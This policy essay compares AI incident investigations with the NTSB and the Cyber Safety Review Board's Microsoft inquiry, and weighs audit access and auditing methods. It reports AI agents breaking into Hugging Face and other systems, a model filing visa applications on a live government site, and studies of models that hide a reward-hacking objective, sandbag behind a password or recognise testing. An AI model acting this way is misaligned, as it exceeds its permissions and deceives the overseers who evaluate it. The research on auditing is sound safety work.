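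The review board gathered its evidence through requests. It interviewed 20 organisations, including the FBI, affected US departments and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Microsoft gave briefings and written answers from November 2023, and the board acknowledged that the company cooperated fully. The board also asked Google, Amazon and Oracle how they protected their own keys, and so established that competitors used safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Investigators working inside one company cannot easily make that comparison.

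Some of the evidence existed only because another body had used compulsory power. The hackers had rented a server from a US company, and within a week of the State Department's discovery, the government had used legal process to obtain a copy of the server's disk. The copy showed much about how the hackers worked.

Microsoft had reasons to cooperate that a smaller AI developer might not share, since the US government was both a victim of the break-in and an important customer. Even so, the company was slow to correct the public record. In a September 2023 blog post, it said the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the review board in November but left the post unchanged.

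When the review board asked Microsoft about its plans for the post, the company replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged legal advice. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions and eight days before the date on the finished report. The prospect of criticism in a public report probably helped bring about the correction. A subpoena might not have, because legal privilege usually protects advice from subpoenas too.

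### What the review board found and could not find

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It cited the errors with the key, the uncorrected blog post and Microsoft's failure to notice the theft on its own. The State Department discovered the break-in because it had bought a premium licence that included logs of access to individual emails. Its staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual activity in those logs.

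Few if any of the other victims had the premium logs. Microsoft switched them on after the attack but could not supply earlier records, because it had never collected them. It first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but later provided logs showing that they had got in on 6 June. British investigators could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity. They followed Microsoft's initial advice and spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices to test a theory that proved wrong. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion as a whole may have begun before the published date of 15 May.

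The most important question, how the hackers had obtained the key, remained open. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer that could break its encryption, and was still investigating nine months later. It knew that the same group had entered its corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's compromised device, but it had no direct evidence connecting that intrusion to the theft of the key. It also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, tried to reproduce the attack but managed only the later steps because it did not have the stolen key. A board with subpoena power would also have failed to find the answer, because the logs that could have provided it did not exist.

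The review board recommended that cloud companies include security logs in their basic service and keep them for at least six months. It wanted them to keep records of access to signing keys for at least two years after a key expired. It also asked CISA to check every year which safeguards the companies had adopted and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer.

Microsoft made its most urgent repairs long before the report. By early July 2023 it had revoked the stolen key, fixed the flaw that exposed business accounts, replaced other keys and improved its monitoring. In November it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. After the report, it expanded the programme and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credits Microsoft with a significant effort to improve its foundations,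 but he helped write the report and may be inclined to see its effects. Microsoft was also under pressure from Congress and from a second break-in, by Russian hackers, disclosed in January 2024. The report probably added to the pressure, but nobody can say how much of the change it caused.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, so the review board never had the chance to check. The dismissals also cut short the board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies.

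| | National Transportation Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Presidential order |
| Evidence | Can subpoena witnesses and records, and test parts | Depended on cooperation |
| Members | Five, whom the Senate confirms for five-year terms | Officials and private experts whom the department could dismiss |
| Choice of cases | Law requires it to investigate many accidents | Mostly up to the secretary of homeland security |
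| Use of its reports in damages suits | Barred by law | No special bar |

A board that depends on a department for its cases will find it harder to investigate something that might embarrass that department. Biden's order told the review board to begin with the hacking campaign that used software from SolarWinds, a supplier to many government agencies, but the department gave it a different subject.

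A statute offers better but incomplete protection. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, though the NTSB continued to work and publish.

### Proposals for an AI board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed an AI equivalent of the NTSB, a National Algorithms Safety Board that would review plans for important systems, monitor them in use and investigate their failures. This role was broader than the NTSB's and would have reduced the separation that makes the NTSB useful, because a board that had approved a system's plans would later have to decide whether those plans caused a failure.

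The incidents of 2026 led to more specific demands, including Arnold and Llerena's call for a federal body with compulsory powers. GovAI's brief recommends compulsory independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. It proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve, and that developers be required to plan repairs, which someone would then check. Either a board or a regulator could do most of this work. The brief also proposes trials of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. These would go further than the NTSB's rule on damages suits if they also protected companies from penalties.

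Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) aims to improve the tracking and processing of AI incidents. In November, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board after a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board created by statute would be harder to close than the Cyber Safety Review Board was. But without subpoena power and secure terms for its members, it could easily repeat the earlier board's problems.

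The White House has focused on incident reporting. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. Faster reports would help an investigator reach the evidence in time. But Michael's department is a major user of AI, so if it also investigated the incidents, it would have the same kind of conflict of interest that led Congress to separate the NTSB from the transport department.

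### How far the comparison with aviation holds

The NTSB looks for the causes of accidents whether or not anyone broke a rule, and it can find that a rule was inadequate. Sceptics point out that the FAA certifies an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, so investigators can compare the wreckage with an approved specification, whereas AI developers mostly set their own standards. But the United States began investigating crashes before it had a mature certification system. The 1926 law that introduced federal certification of aircraft also told the Commerce Department to find the causes of crashes.

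Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash, while a cloud customer may have switched logging off. The Microsoft inquiry suggests how seriously missing logs can hinder an investigation. But aircraft carry recorders because governments required them, and governments could also require AI developers to keep specified records. Aviation records can be incomplete too. In the door-panel case, the cockpit recording was lost, and Boeing had not made the required record of the panel's removal. The NTSB still established that the bolts were missing, partly because it could examine the panel itself. An AI investigator would have a similar advantage only if the developer preserved the exact model in a form that others could run.

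Models also change much faster than aircraft. The NTSB took more than 17 months to complete its door-panel report, and a developer might replace a model several times over that period. An investigation could still be useful, because the cause of a failure often remains after the model is replaced. OpenAI could retire every model that attacked Hugging Face and still run its next test with the same weak barriers between agents. A board can also publish urgent findings early. After the collision near Washington, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations within six weeks, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. Even six weeks may be too long for an AI failure that is still spreading, so a regulator would need separate powers to stop it.

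The hardest difference to overcome is that the developer holds most of the evidence. Crash investigators can often take custody of wreckage because it lies in a public place, but after an AI failure, outsiders may not know which transcripts exist. A subpoena helps only if investigators can recognise when something is missing, as METR's investigators did with the help of the agents' message board. Unlike METR, a public board could also demand records from a cloud host or a victim such as Hugging Face and check the developer's transcripts against them. This would help little if the failure was confined to the developer's own computers.

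An AI board would also have to choose its cases. Aviation accidents are fairly easy to recognise, but AI systems make mistakes constantly, and few warrant a national inquiry. The NTSB already separates large cases from small ones, and in 2025 its members adopted 18 investigation reports themselves and left 1,418 to staff. An AI board could reserve full inquiries for events such as the Hugging Face attack and look for patterns in shorter reports. One missed case of sepsis would probably not justify sending investigators to the developer, but similar reports from five hospitals in the same week might.

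Finding enough independent experts would be as difficult for a board as for the European Commission. Aviation law offers a possible compromise. When an accident raises a substantial question about public safety, the U.S. Code allows the NTSB to set up a special board with one of its own members and two qualified members of the public, who cannot have a financial interest in an aviation company involved in the accident. A similar rule for AI would exclude someone who owned OpenAI shares from an inquiry into OpenAI, but not a researcher who had once tested a competitor's model. The researcher might still be influenced by a wish for future access, as METR's investigators admitted they might be, so a board would benefit from permanent technical staff whose access did not depend on invitations.

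### Running beside a prosecution or a lawsuit

California's lawsuit against OpenAI would not have to stop while a board investigated. In aviation, lawsuits and safety investigations regularly run at the same time. Litigants cannot use the NTSB's analysis and conclusions, but they can use its investigators' factual reports and collect their own evidence from the company. They can also question the investigators about what they observed, though not about their opinions on the cause.

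A similar rule for AI would let California use the transcripts a board had collected, but the state would have to prove for itself that OpenAI had been negligent. Victims would lose very little, and a company could not hide evidence from a court by giving it to the board first. But the same openness is likely to make witnesses less candid. If an engineer tells investigators that she ignored a warning, someone else may use her statement, even if the final report cannot appear in court.

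This problem arose in the door-panel case in 2024, when the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation while the NTSB was still interviewing factory workers. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that attention to workers' names could discourage them from coming forward, and that she had instructed her staff to protect their identities. An AI board could go further by keeping interview records confidential, while leaving logs, test results and company documents available to the courts. Prosecutors could still question the engineer themselves, subject to her right to remain silent. Confidentiality would give her a better reason to be frank with the board, but it would make some prosecutions harder.

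The two inquiries may also want to use the same evidence in incompatible ways. Prosecutors want an untouched copy of a model, while a board wants to run it under different conditions to see what changes. This conflict is easier to resolve than one over a broken engine part that a test would destroy, because digital evidence can be copied. The developer could make verified copies of the model and its logs at the start, one for each inquiry and one sealed in case of a dispute.

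The law would also have to specify whether the board or the FBI leads an investigation. When the attorney general concludes that someone may have caused a transport accident through an intentional crime, the NTSB gives up its priority to the FBI, though it may continue its own work. This rule assumes that a person intended the crime, but the attack on Hugging Face may have happened without any human wanting it. If legislators copied the rule without addressing such cases, the board and the FBI could spend the first days after an attack arguing over who should secure the evidence.

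## The case for narrow outside powers

Invited investigators, private auditors, regulators and accident boards would all increase the number of people who can see inside an AI developer, and some critics want to keep that number small. They accept that a company must be accountable for harm it causes, but they would tie an outsider's access to a particular harm and end it once the outsider has an answer. In the hospital's case, a court might order the software firm to hand over the request logs for the patients with sepsis, and the developer its change history for those weeks. Nobody would receive the model's weights or other customers' conversations, or return each year to check the developer's general conduct.

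### Who wants less access

Few opponents of broad access have set out such a scheme in full, but David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, comes close. In September 2026 he said developers should make their own products safe without government intervention. He agreed with Lina Khan, former head of the FTC, that companies should be liable for their models and could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe ones. According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of his Bloomberg interview, Sacks would also accept some transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent of AI companies.

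Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His administration had strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. But it does not object to auditors as such. At the end of September, six companies signed a White House plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the plan as keeping to self-regulation. Each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

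Senator Ted Cruz has called even official guidance on AI "something out of Orwell", according to IAPP. A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner in the autumn (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). But not everyone who opposes an audit bill opposes audits. Civil society and labour groups objected to the June draft, as did industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and worker and consumer advocates have long fought federal preemption of state laws.

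The most detailed objections to compulsory audits came from trade groups that tried to stop the Illinois Act. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called everything in it "defensible" except the audit requirement (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Act, which would require them to hire auditors, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. Critics took such support as a sign that the Act suits the largest companies.

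### Auditors as targets

Thieves who want a developer's secrets can attack the developer or an outsider it has given access to. In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own.

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, behind a Google login. AI had written most of the application, which contained a flaw that silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, probably by searching newly registered websites, and asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets a program use a developer's models. Over three weeks the attacker used the key to consume credits worth about $600,000. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so the key had no spending limit and METR received no bill that could have alerted it. METR's staff were also accustomed to heavy use and false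 error messages.

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. During the same period, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer accidentally let people query unpublished data. The database should have held only material from public models, but it also contained some from private ones. METR took the viewer offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. It learned of the flaw when an independent security researcher reported it.

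METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive data in either incident, and its security consultant confirmed its findings on the March theft. The stolen key gave access only to public models. METR keeps keys to unreleased models and models without safeguards behind stricter barriers, which limited the damage. By May, those barriers had already failed for some of the data, although METR thinks it highly unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw.

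A worse break-in could do harm well beyond one company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its spring work, which used non-public information from four rival developers. A thief who broke into such an auditor might learn something about all of them. A law that made every developer hire from the same few auditors would concentrate the risk further.

Supporters of outside access reply that a mistake on someone's personal server matters much less if auditors read records at the developer's office, on machines with no internet connection, and take no copies away. The developer can also vet the auditors first. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adds options such as tiers of access for different staff, and limits on how long a login lasts and how much it can retrieve.

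These measures, apart from vetting, would probably have prevented both of METR's incidents. Background checks look for dishonesty or outside pressure, whereas the researcher whose server exposed the key made a mistake. Vetting also delays the work and excludes some capable people. On-site reading has drawbacks too. METR's investigators left OpenAI without some of the excerpts they needed. An isolated machine would also stop investigators from sending long transcripts to an outside AI model for analysis, so they would have to read by hand or rely on a model the developer installed.

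A developer could avoid most of the exposure by using its own auditors, who report to the board. Gomez and colleagues recommend a mix of employees and outside specialists, with fewer people allowed to see the most sensitive material. They acknowledge that in-house auditors raise more concerns about independence. An in-house team would be a sensible addition to outside scrutiny, but it could not reassure a hospital that suspected the developer of hiding something.

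### Patients' words and companies' secrets

The triage assistant's request logs contain patients' symptoms, and an investigator who asked for every log from the week of the update would read about many people whom the assistant had rated correctly. A search of the developer's transcripts could also include conversations unrelated to medicine. None of these people agreed to let an outsider read their words. Anthropic restricts even its own engineers' access to conversations, so a broad power could give an outside investigator more access than the company gives its staff.

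Companies also fear for their trade secrets. METR puts information about model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category. An auditor who has learned how one developer trains its models will still know it when she audits a competitor. The Illinois legislature responded to such worries by adding rules to protect proprietary information before it passed the Act, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Yet investigators most need to know about internal incidents, and a company can use a legitimate claim of secrecy to hide an embarrassing incident.

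One safeguard is a filtered query. The investigator might ask for every case in which a patient had low blood pressure and the assistant advised waiting. The software firm, or a neutral third party, would run the search, replace names with codes and return only the matches. The hospital's records would have to use the same codes so that the investigator could match the assistant's answers to patients' blood results.

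A filtered search shows the investigator only what she knew to ask for, and it can miss most of the evidence, as OpenAI's first search did. She could find out how much the filter misses by reading a small random sample of complete records on site, which would still expose far fewer conversations than an unrestricted search.

Under a confidentiality duty, by contrast, the investigator can read the full records but may not repeat what she learns, much as a developer's outside lawyers may read parts of the European Commission's file that they cannot share with their client. This protects the evidence less well against theft, and it restricts the inquiry later. She may be unable to have another expert check her reasoning, or to warn a second hospital that uses the same model. The public has to trust conclusions whose evidence it cannot see, as it did with METR's November study of Anthropic. A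 law could ease these restrictions with an exception for urgent warnings.

The EU's Digital Services Act already provides a form of narrow access. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) explains that "vetted researchers" from research organisations can apply to study particular risks on very large platforms. A public authority then requests the data, and the platform must supply it or an effective alternative. A similar procedure for AI would let the authority reject a request that was broader than its purpose required. It would suit a study of patterns across hospitals better than an urgent inquiry, because researchers would first have to write an application and wait for approval.

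### Audits without standards

The trade groups complained mainly that the Illinois Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" that do not exist for the safety of advanced AI. NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) calls compliance impossible. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) adds that auditors cannot measure terms as vague as "meaningful human oversight". The Consumer Technology Association told the bill's sponsor that there were too few qualified auditors. The Act describes "a profession that does not exist", according to a Chicago Tribune column that Bramwell (2026) republished as *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*. The state senate's Republican leader said in committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators later tightened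 the clause on who qualifies.

In *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026), CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications firms, warned of "process for process's sake". It wanted Illinois to copy Virginia, which ordered a study of whether independent verification is feasible before requiring it. The study will consider, among other things, whether objective measures exist and whether the state could license the organisations that do the verification.

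The NYU Stern Center finds the argument about missing expertise weak because audits do not begin until 2028, and it thinks the law will help create that expertise. The claim that the audits are impossible also looks weaker since the White House agreement, in which six leading companies promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois would require it. The companies expect either to find competent auditors or to face undemanding audits.

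Illinois auditors can start without an agreed measure of safety because they mainly check whether a company follows its own framework. But many people would take a favourable report to mean that the company's models are safe, even if its framework was undemanding.

Terzis and colleagues worry about who will do the audits. They compared the audit rules in the Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act with what companies told officials and what audit firms were advertising. When the law does not specify methods, the firms it recognises as auditors gain the authority to decide what the rules mean in practice. Large traditional auditors may use standard procedures that they can sell to many clients, and spread the work among subcontractors on tight schedules. Researchers' more ambitious methods may then disappear, and auditing becomes a market in which firms sell routine reassurance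 to clients who need an acceptable report.

The paper is a forecast about online platforms. Terzis and colleagues do not conclude that such laws must fail, and their criticism supports stronger rules for auditors at least as well as it supports having no audits. AI adds a difficulty because findings about a model go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues expect checks of a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, as people find new ways around its safeguards, and checks of who can stop a release to stay useful longer. They cite a gap of about 110 days between major releases. At that rate, a developer would release three models between annual audits.

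An audit report can reduce the danger of false reassurance by naming the models it covers, setting an expiry date and listing what the auditor could not see. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports showed that outsiders can withhold reassurance. Without audits, the public has only the company's own assurances, which may be even more misleading.

### Staff time and missing records

NetChoice argues that money developers spend on compliance cannot go to new capabilities or safety research, and that small companies suffer most. The second point hardly applies to Illinois, where only the largest developers must hire an auditor. The maximum penalty of $3 million that NetChoice cites is less than 0.6% of such a company's annual revenue. The June federal draft was harsher, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands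 in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), so a single violation could cost $30 million in a month.

The demand on scarce staff is a more serious concern than the money. Within a year a large developer might have to answer to an Illinois auditor, a federally licensed one, the European Commission and the auditor it promised the White House. The people who best understand a model's failures would have to explain them each time, when they should be preventing the next one.

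Neither NetChoice nor CCIA estimates what an audit would cost, and Gomez and colleagues rate the burden only as low, medium or high. They judge that testing a model's behaviour is the most expensive part and the most disruptive to releases, because it needs rare specialists and repeated tests. Checks on logging and security fall in the middle, and reviews of management cost least. A combined audit is expensive, but the company can plan it around releases and use the same evidence for several parts. Regulators could extend this saving by accepting one another's audits, as Illinois may do with an equivalent federal one. Without figures, it is unclear whether the combined demands would occupy five safety researchers or fifty.

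Compelled disclosure might also lead companies to keep fewer records. A manager who expects a regulator to read her messages may discuss a worrying test by telephone, and a lawyer may advise deleting transcripts as soon as the law allows. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Companies can be guarded even when they don't expect a subpoena, as Microsoft was with the Cyber Safety Review Board. They also have their own reasons to keep technical records. Anthropic, for example, could not have found its models' break-ins without stored transcripts.

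The usual remedy is to specify which records a company must keep, as GovAI proposes. That would work better for logs than for conversations between managers. It would also conflict with the privacy argument, because a thief could steal any transcript that a company keeps for investigators.

### What better design can fix

Any scheme would leave some risk to security and privacy. A vetted auditor on an isolated machine can still be careless, and she will remember some of what she has read. These risks count against all outside access, but how much they count depends on what she sees. They are a strong reason not to let a copy of the weights leave the developer's premises, but only a weak reason not to let her read 20 patients' logs, with the names removed, at the software firm.

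The lack of standards is a much stronger objection to safety certificates than to investigations. An investigator can discover that the blood results never reached the model without an agreed definition of acceptable risk. Duplicate audits are also a design fault, which legislators could correct without giving up access. The companies' complaint would not disappear entirely, because even a single well-planned audit takes staff time.

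Narrow powers also have a weakness, because nobody can use them until someone notices the harm. Doctors might blame a late diagnosis of sepsis on a busy night, and then no court would order the logs. As far as anyone knows, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a power that required an injury would not have covered it. Legislators could count unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems as a harm, which would cover that attack and the incidents at Anthropic. But an outsider with narrow powers still could not examine a developer whose safeguards had stopped working but had not yet let anything through, which is a problem annual audits are meant to catch.

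## How much access finds the cause of a failure

Opponents of broad access might still let investigators send test questions to a model, because this reveals neither the model's weights nor any patient's words. Many supporters of outside scrutiny also want investigators to examine the weights and training data and talk to the staff. Each addition brings some of the security and privacy risks that opponents fear, so the case for it depends on whether it lets investigators answer questions they couldn't answer with narrower access.

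### What each kind of access can answer

With black-box access, an investigator can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. In the hospital's case, she could invent 500 patients with sepsis and count how often the assistant rates them as able to wait. She could then change one detail at a time, such as age or blood pressure, to find out what affects the rating. This would show whether a fault exists, how common it is and what triggers it, but not how the model reaches its answers or what in its training caused the fault. If she can query only the finished assistant, she also cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model, the system prompt or the scaffolding.

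White-box access lets her examine the model's weights and internal workings. She can record its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and look for signs that it registered a low blood pressure before it recommended waiting. She can also fine-tune a copy (train it a little further) to see whether it has an ability it does not normally show. She could not learn from any of this whether the blood results reached the model on the night in question, or why the developer released the update.

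For those questions she needs documents, data and people. Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal auditors, sort this material into four types: structural (organisation charts and safety policies), procedural (internal reports and control designs), operational (staff interviews, incident records and test results) and technical (logs and code). An engineer might explain in ten minutes that her team had no sepsis cases in its tests, which querying the system would not reveal. But the engineer may misremember, and a design document describes what the system should do, which may differ from what it does. Training data has a similar limit, since it shows only what a model could have learned.

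There are also intermediate arrangements, known as grey-box access. For example, a developer might disclose the probability the model gave each possible answer. The investigator could then see whether "urgent" was a close second or had a very low probability.

### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outsiders who tested leading private models had only that and a little documentation. In 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, Google had told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. The paper calls this claim unsubstantiated.

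Their main argument is that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. An auditor has to guess which ones matter, so she can easily miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. She also cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a dangerous answer, she may not learn that the model behind it produced one. A developer that knows her questions in advance can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

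White-box methods let an auditor calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, so she can search for failures with less guesswork. Documents and data help her choose better tests and trace a problem to a dataset or to one of the developer's decisions. Casper and colleagues add that readers can interpret an audit properly only if they know what access the auditors had.

Auditors can have white-box access without being given a copy of the weights. Under what the paper calls "de facto white-box" access, they can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This would address much of the concern about theft, but not the concern about what auditors remember.

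Later work extends the argument from the model to the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gives three reasons why such tests fall short. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in the test a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

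Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has begun to move into this work. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, also co-authored the 2024 paper. The point about timing is still hard to dispute, since most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. At least one developer, Anthropic, has moved in the same direction, as Abdullahi reported of its arrangement with METR in October.

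### When questions and answers are enough

Some legal questions concern only what a system does. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them checked for disparate impact (a disproportionate effect on a protected group) before first use and every year afterwards. An auditor can measure this without knowing how the tool works.

Cen and Alur argue more broadly in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design before training and the finished model, and conclude that testing the finished model leaves the least ambiguity, because good data and a sensible procedure can still produce a harmful model. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, work on any type of model and can cover situations that have not yet occurred.

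They connect these tests to the law through hypothesis testing, a statistical method for deciding whether the evidence against a presumption is strong enough to reject it. The presumption can match the legal one. Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The tool treats both applicants alike in most pairs, but in the 100 pairs where it doesn't, it favours the man 62 times. A fair tool would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 2% of the time. A court that presumed the tool was fair would therefore find against the company if it accepted a 5% risk of wrongly condemning a fair tool, but not if it accepted only a 1% risk.

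If the law instead put the burden of proof on the company, a 62 to 38 split would certainly not meet it. Even a 52 to 48 split might not, because 100 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate bias. The same black-box evidence can therefore lead to different verdicts depending on who bears the burden, and more access to the model would not settle who should bear it.

Casper and colleagues object that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. This matters little if the law regulates only outcomes and the tests cover the kinds of applicants the tool will actually assess. But it is a serious problem if applicants have a right to know why the tool rejected them, because Casper and colleagues also find black-box explanations unreliable. Cen and Alur concede that tests of a finished model don't reveal intention or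 process, and that black-box access alone can be inefficient or even ineffective.

### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and asking people who do not know what the fault is to find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score from the system that grades it instead of doing the task the score should measure. They then trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

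The experiment showed that auditors can find an objective that a model has learned to hide, but it was too small to show how often they would. If the four teams were a random sample of auditors, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The single failure doesn't show whether that team lacked access, skill or luck. The experiment also used only one model, and it can't be repeated with people who already know that model's hidden objective.

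*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for false alarms by including decoys, harmless models built to look suspicious, which Marks and colleagues had not done. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. At the UK's AISI, a team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three were decoys with odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

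The second team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors of signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one model correctly, missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their transcripts looked like honest failure. The probes did better than the prompts, but the double negatives also triggered them.

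The team then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models and exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still got three of the five wrong. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to remove sandbagging, which is easier than proving it was there. They caution that their models may have been easier to unlock than a model that came to underperform on its own, and that one team and a handful of models are too few to estimate success rates reliably.

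Sheshadri and colleagues made a much larger comparison by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of an open model. They varied the training to produce 56 models, and in most of these, direct questions rarely revealed the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

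| Experiment | What the auditor could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Transcripts, prompts and probes | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same, plus further training of the models | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% of runs succeeded |
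| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and a white-box tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% of runs succeeded |

The best black-box tool beat every white-box tool. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Its success seems to contradict the 2024 argument, but the tool requires more control over the input than a chat window gives, so an investigator with an ordinary customer account might not be able to use it.

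Some white-box tools did help. In one version of the model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the scepticism in one of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in eight when it also had a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable themes. Two of the black-box tools raised this to 15.

How the models were trained mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were fairly easy to catch. On models that had learned from example conversations and then had the more effective of two kinds of training against disclosure, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the agent do worse. Nobody knows which kind a model with a real hidden fault would resemble.

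Tools also failed because the agent used them badly, sometimes ignoring a useful one and sometimes following a false lead. In one case, the agent was investigating a model that cheated on coding tests. A white-box tool pointed to the format of programming contests, which was directly relevant, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence, so the ranking of tools could change as models improve. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training.

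All three experiments measure whether auditors can discover what is wrong with a model. An investigator usually knows that already, for example that patients with sepsis have waited too long, and needs to find out why. None of the experiments tests how often auditors can trace a known fault to its cause, so they are better evidence about annual audits, where nobody has yet noticed a problem, than about investigations.

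### METR's list

On 28 July 2026, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate an AI agent that acts against people's intentions. The Decoder summarises the access METR thinks a thorough investigation would need. The table matches each type of access to the question about causes it can best help answer.

| Access | Causal question | What it leaves open |
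|---|---|---|
| Running the models involved | Which features of the situation set off the behaviour? Would the agent have gone further in other circumstances? | Why the model had this tendency |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments needed to rebuild the incident | What did the agents do, in what order, and how did their reasoning change? Did they deceive people or work together? | Whether the written reasoning reflects the real process |
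| Interviews with staff | Which safeguards were active, and what did staff expect the agents to do? | Anything that staff did not notice or will not say |
| Searches of the training data | Had the model done similar things in training, and had training rewarded them? | Whether those examples produced the behaviour |
| Retraining with parts of the data removed | Did those examples produce the behaviour? | Whether other data could have the same effect |

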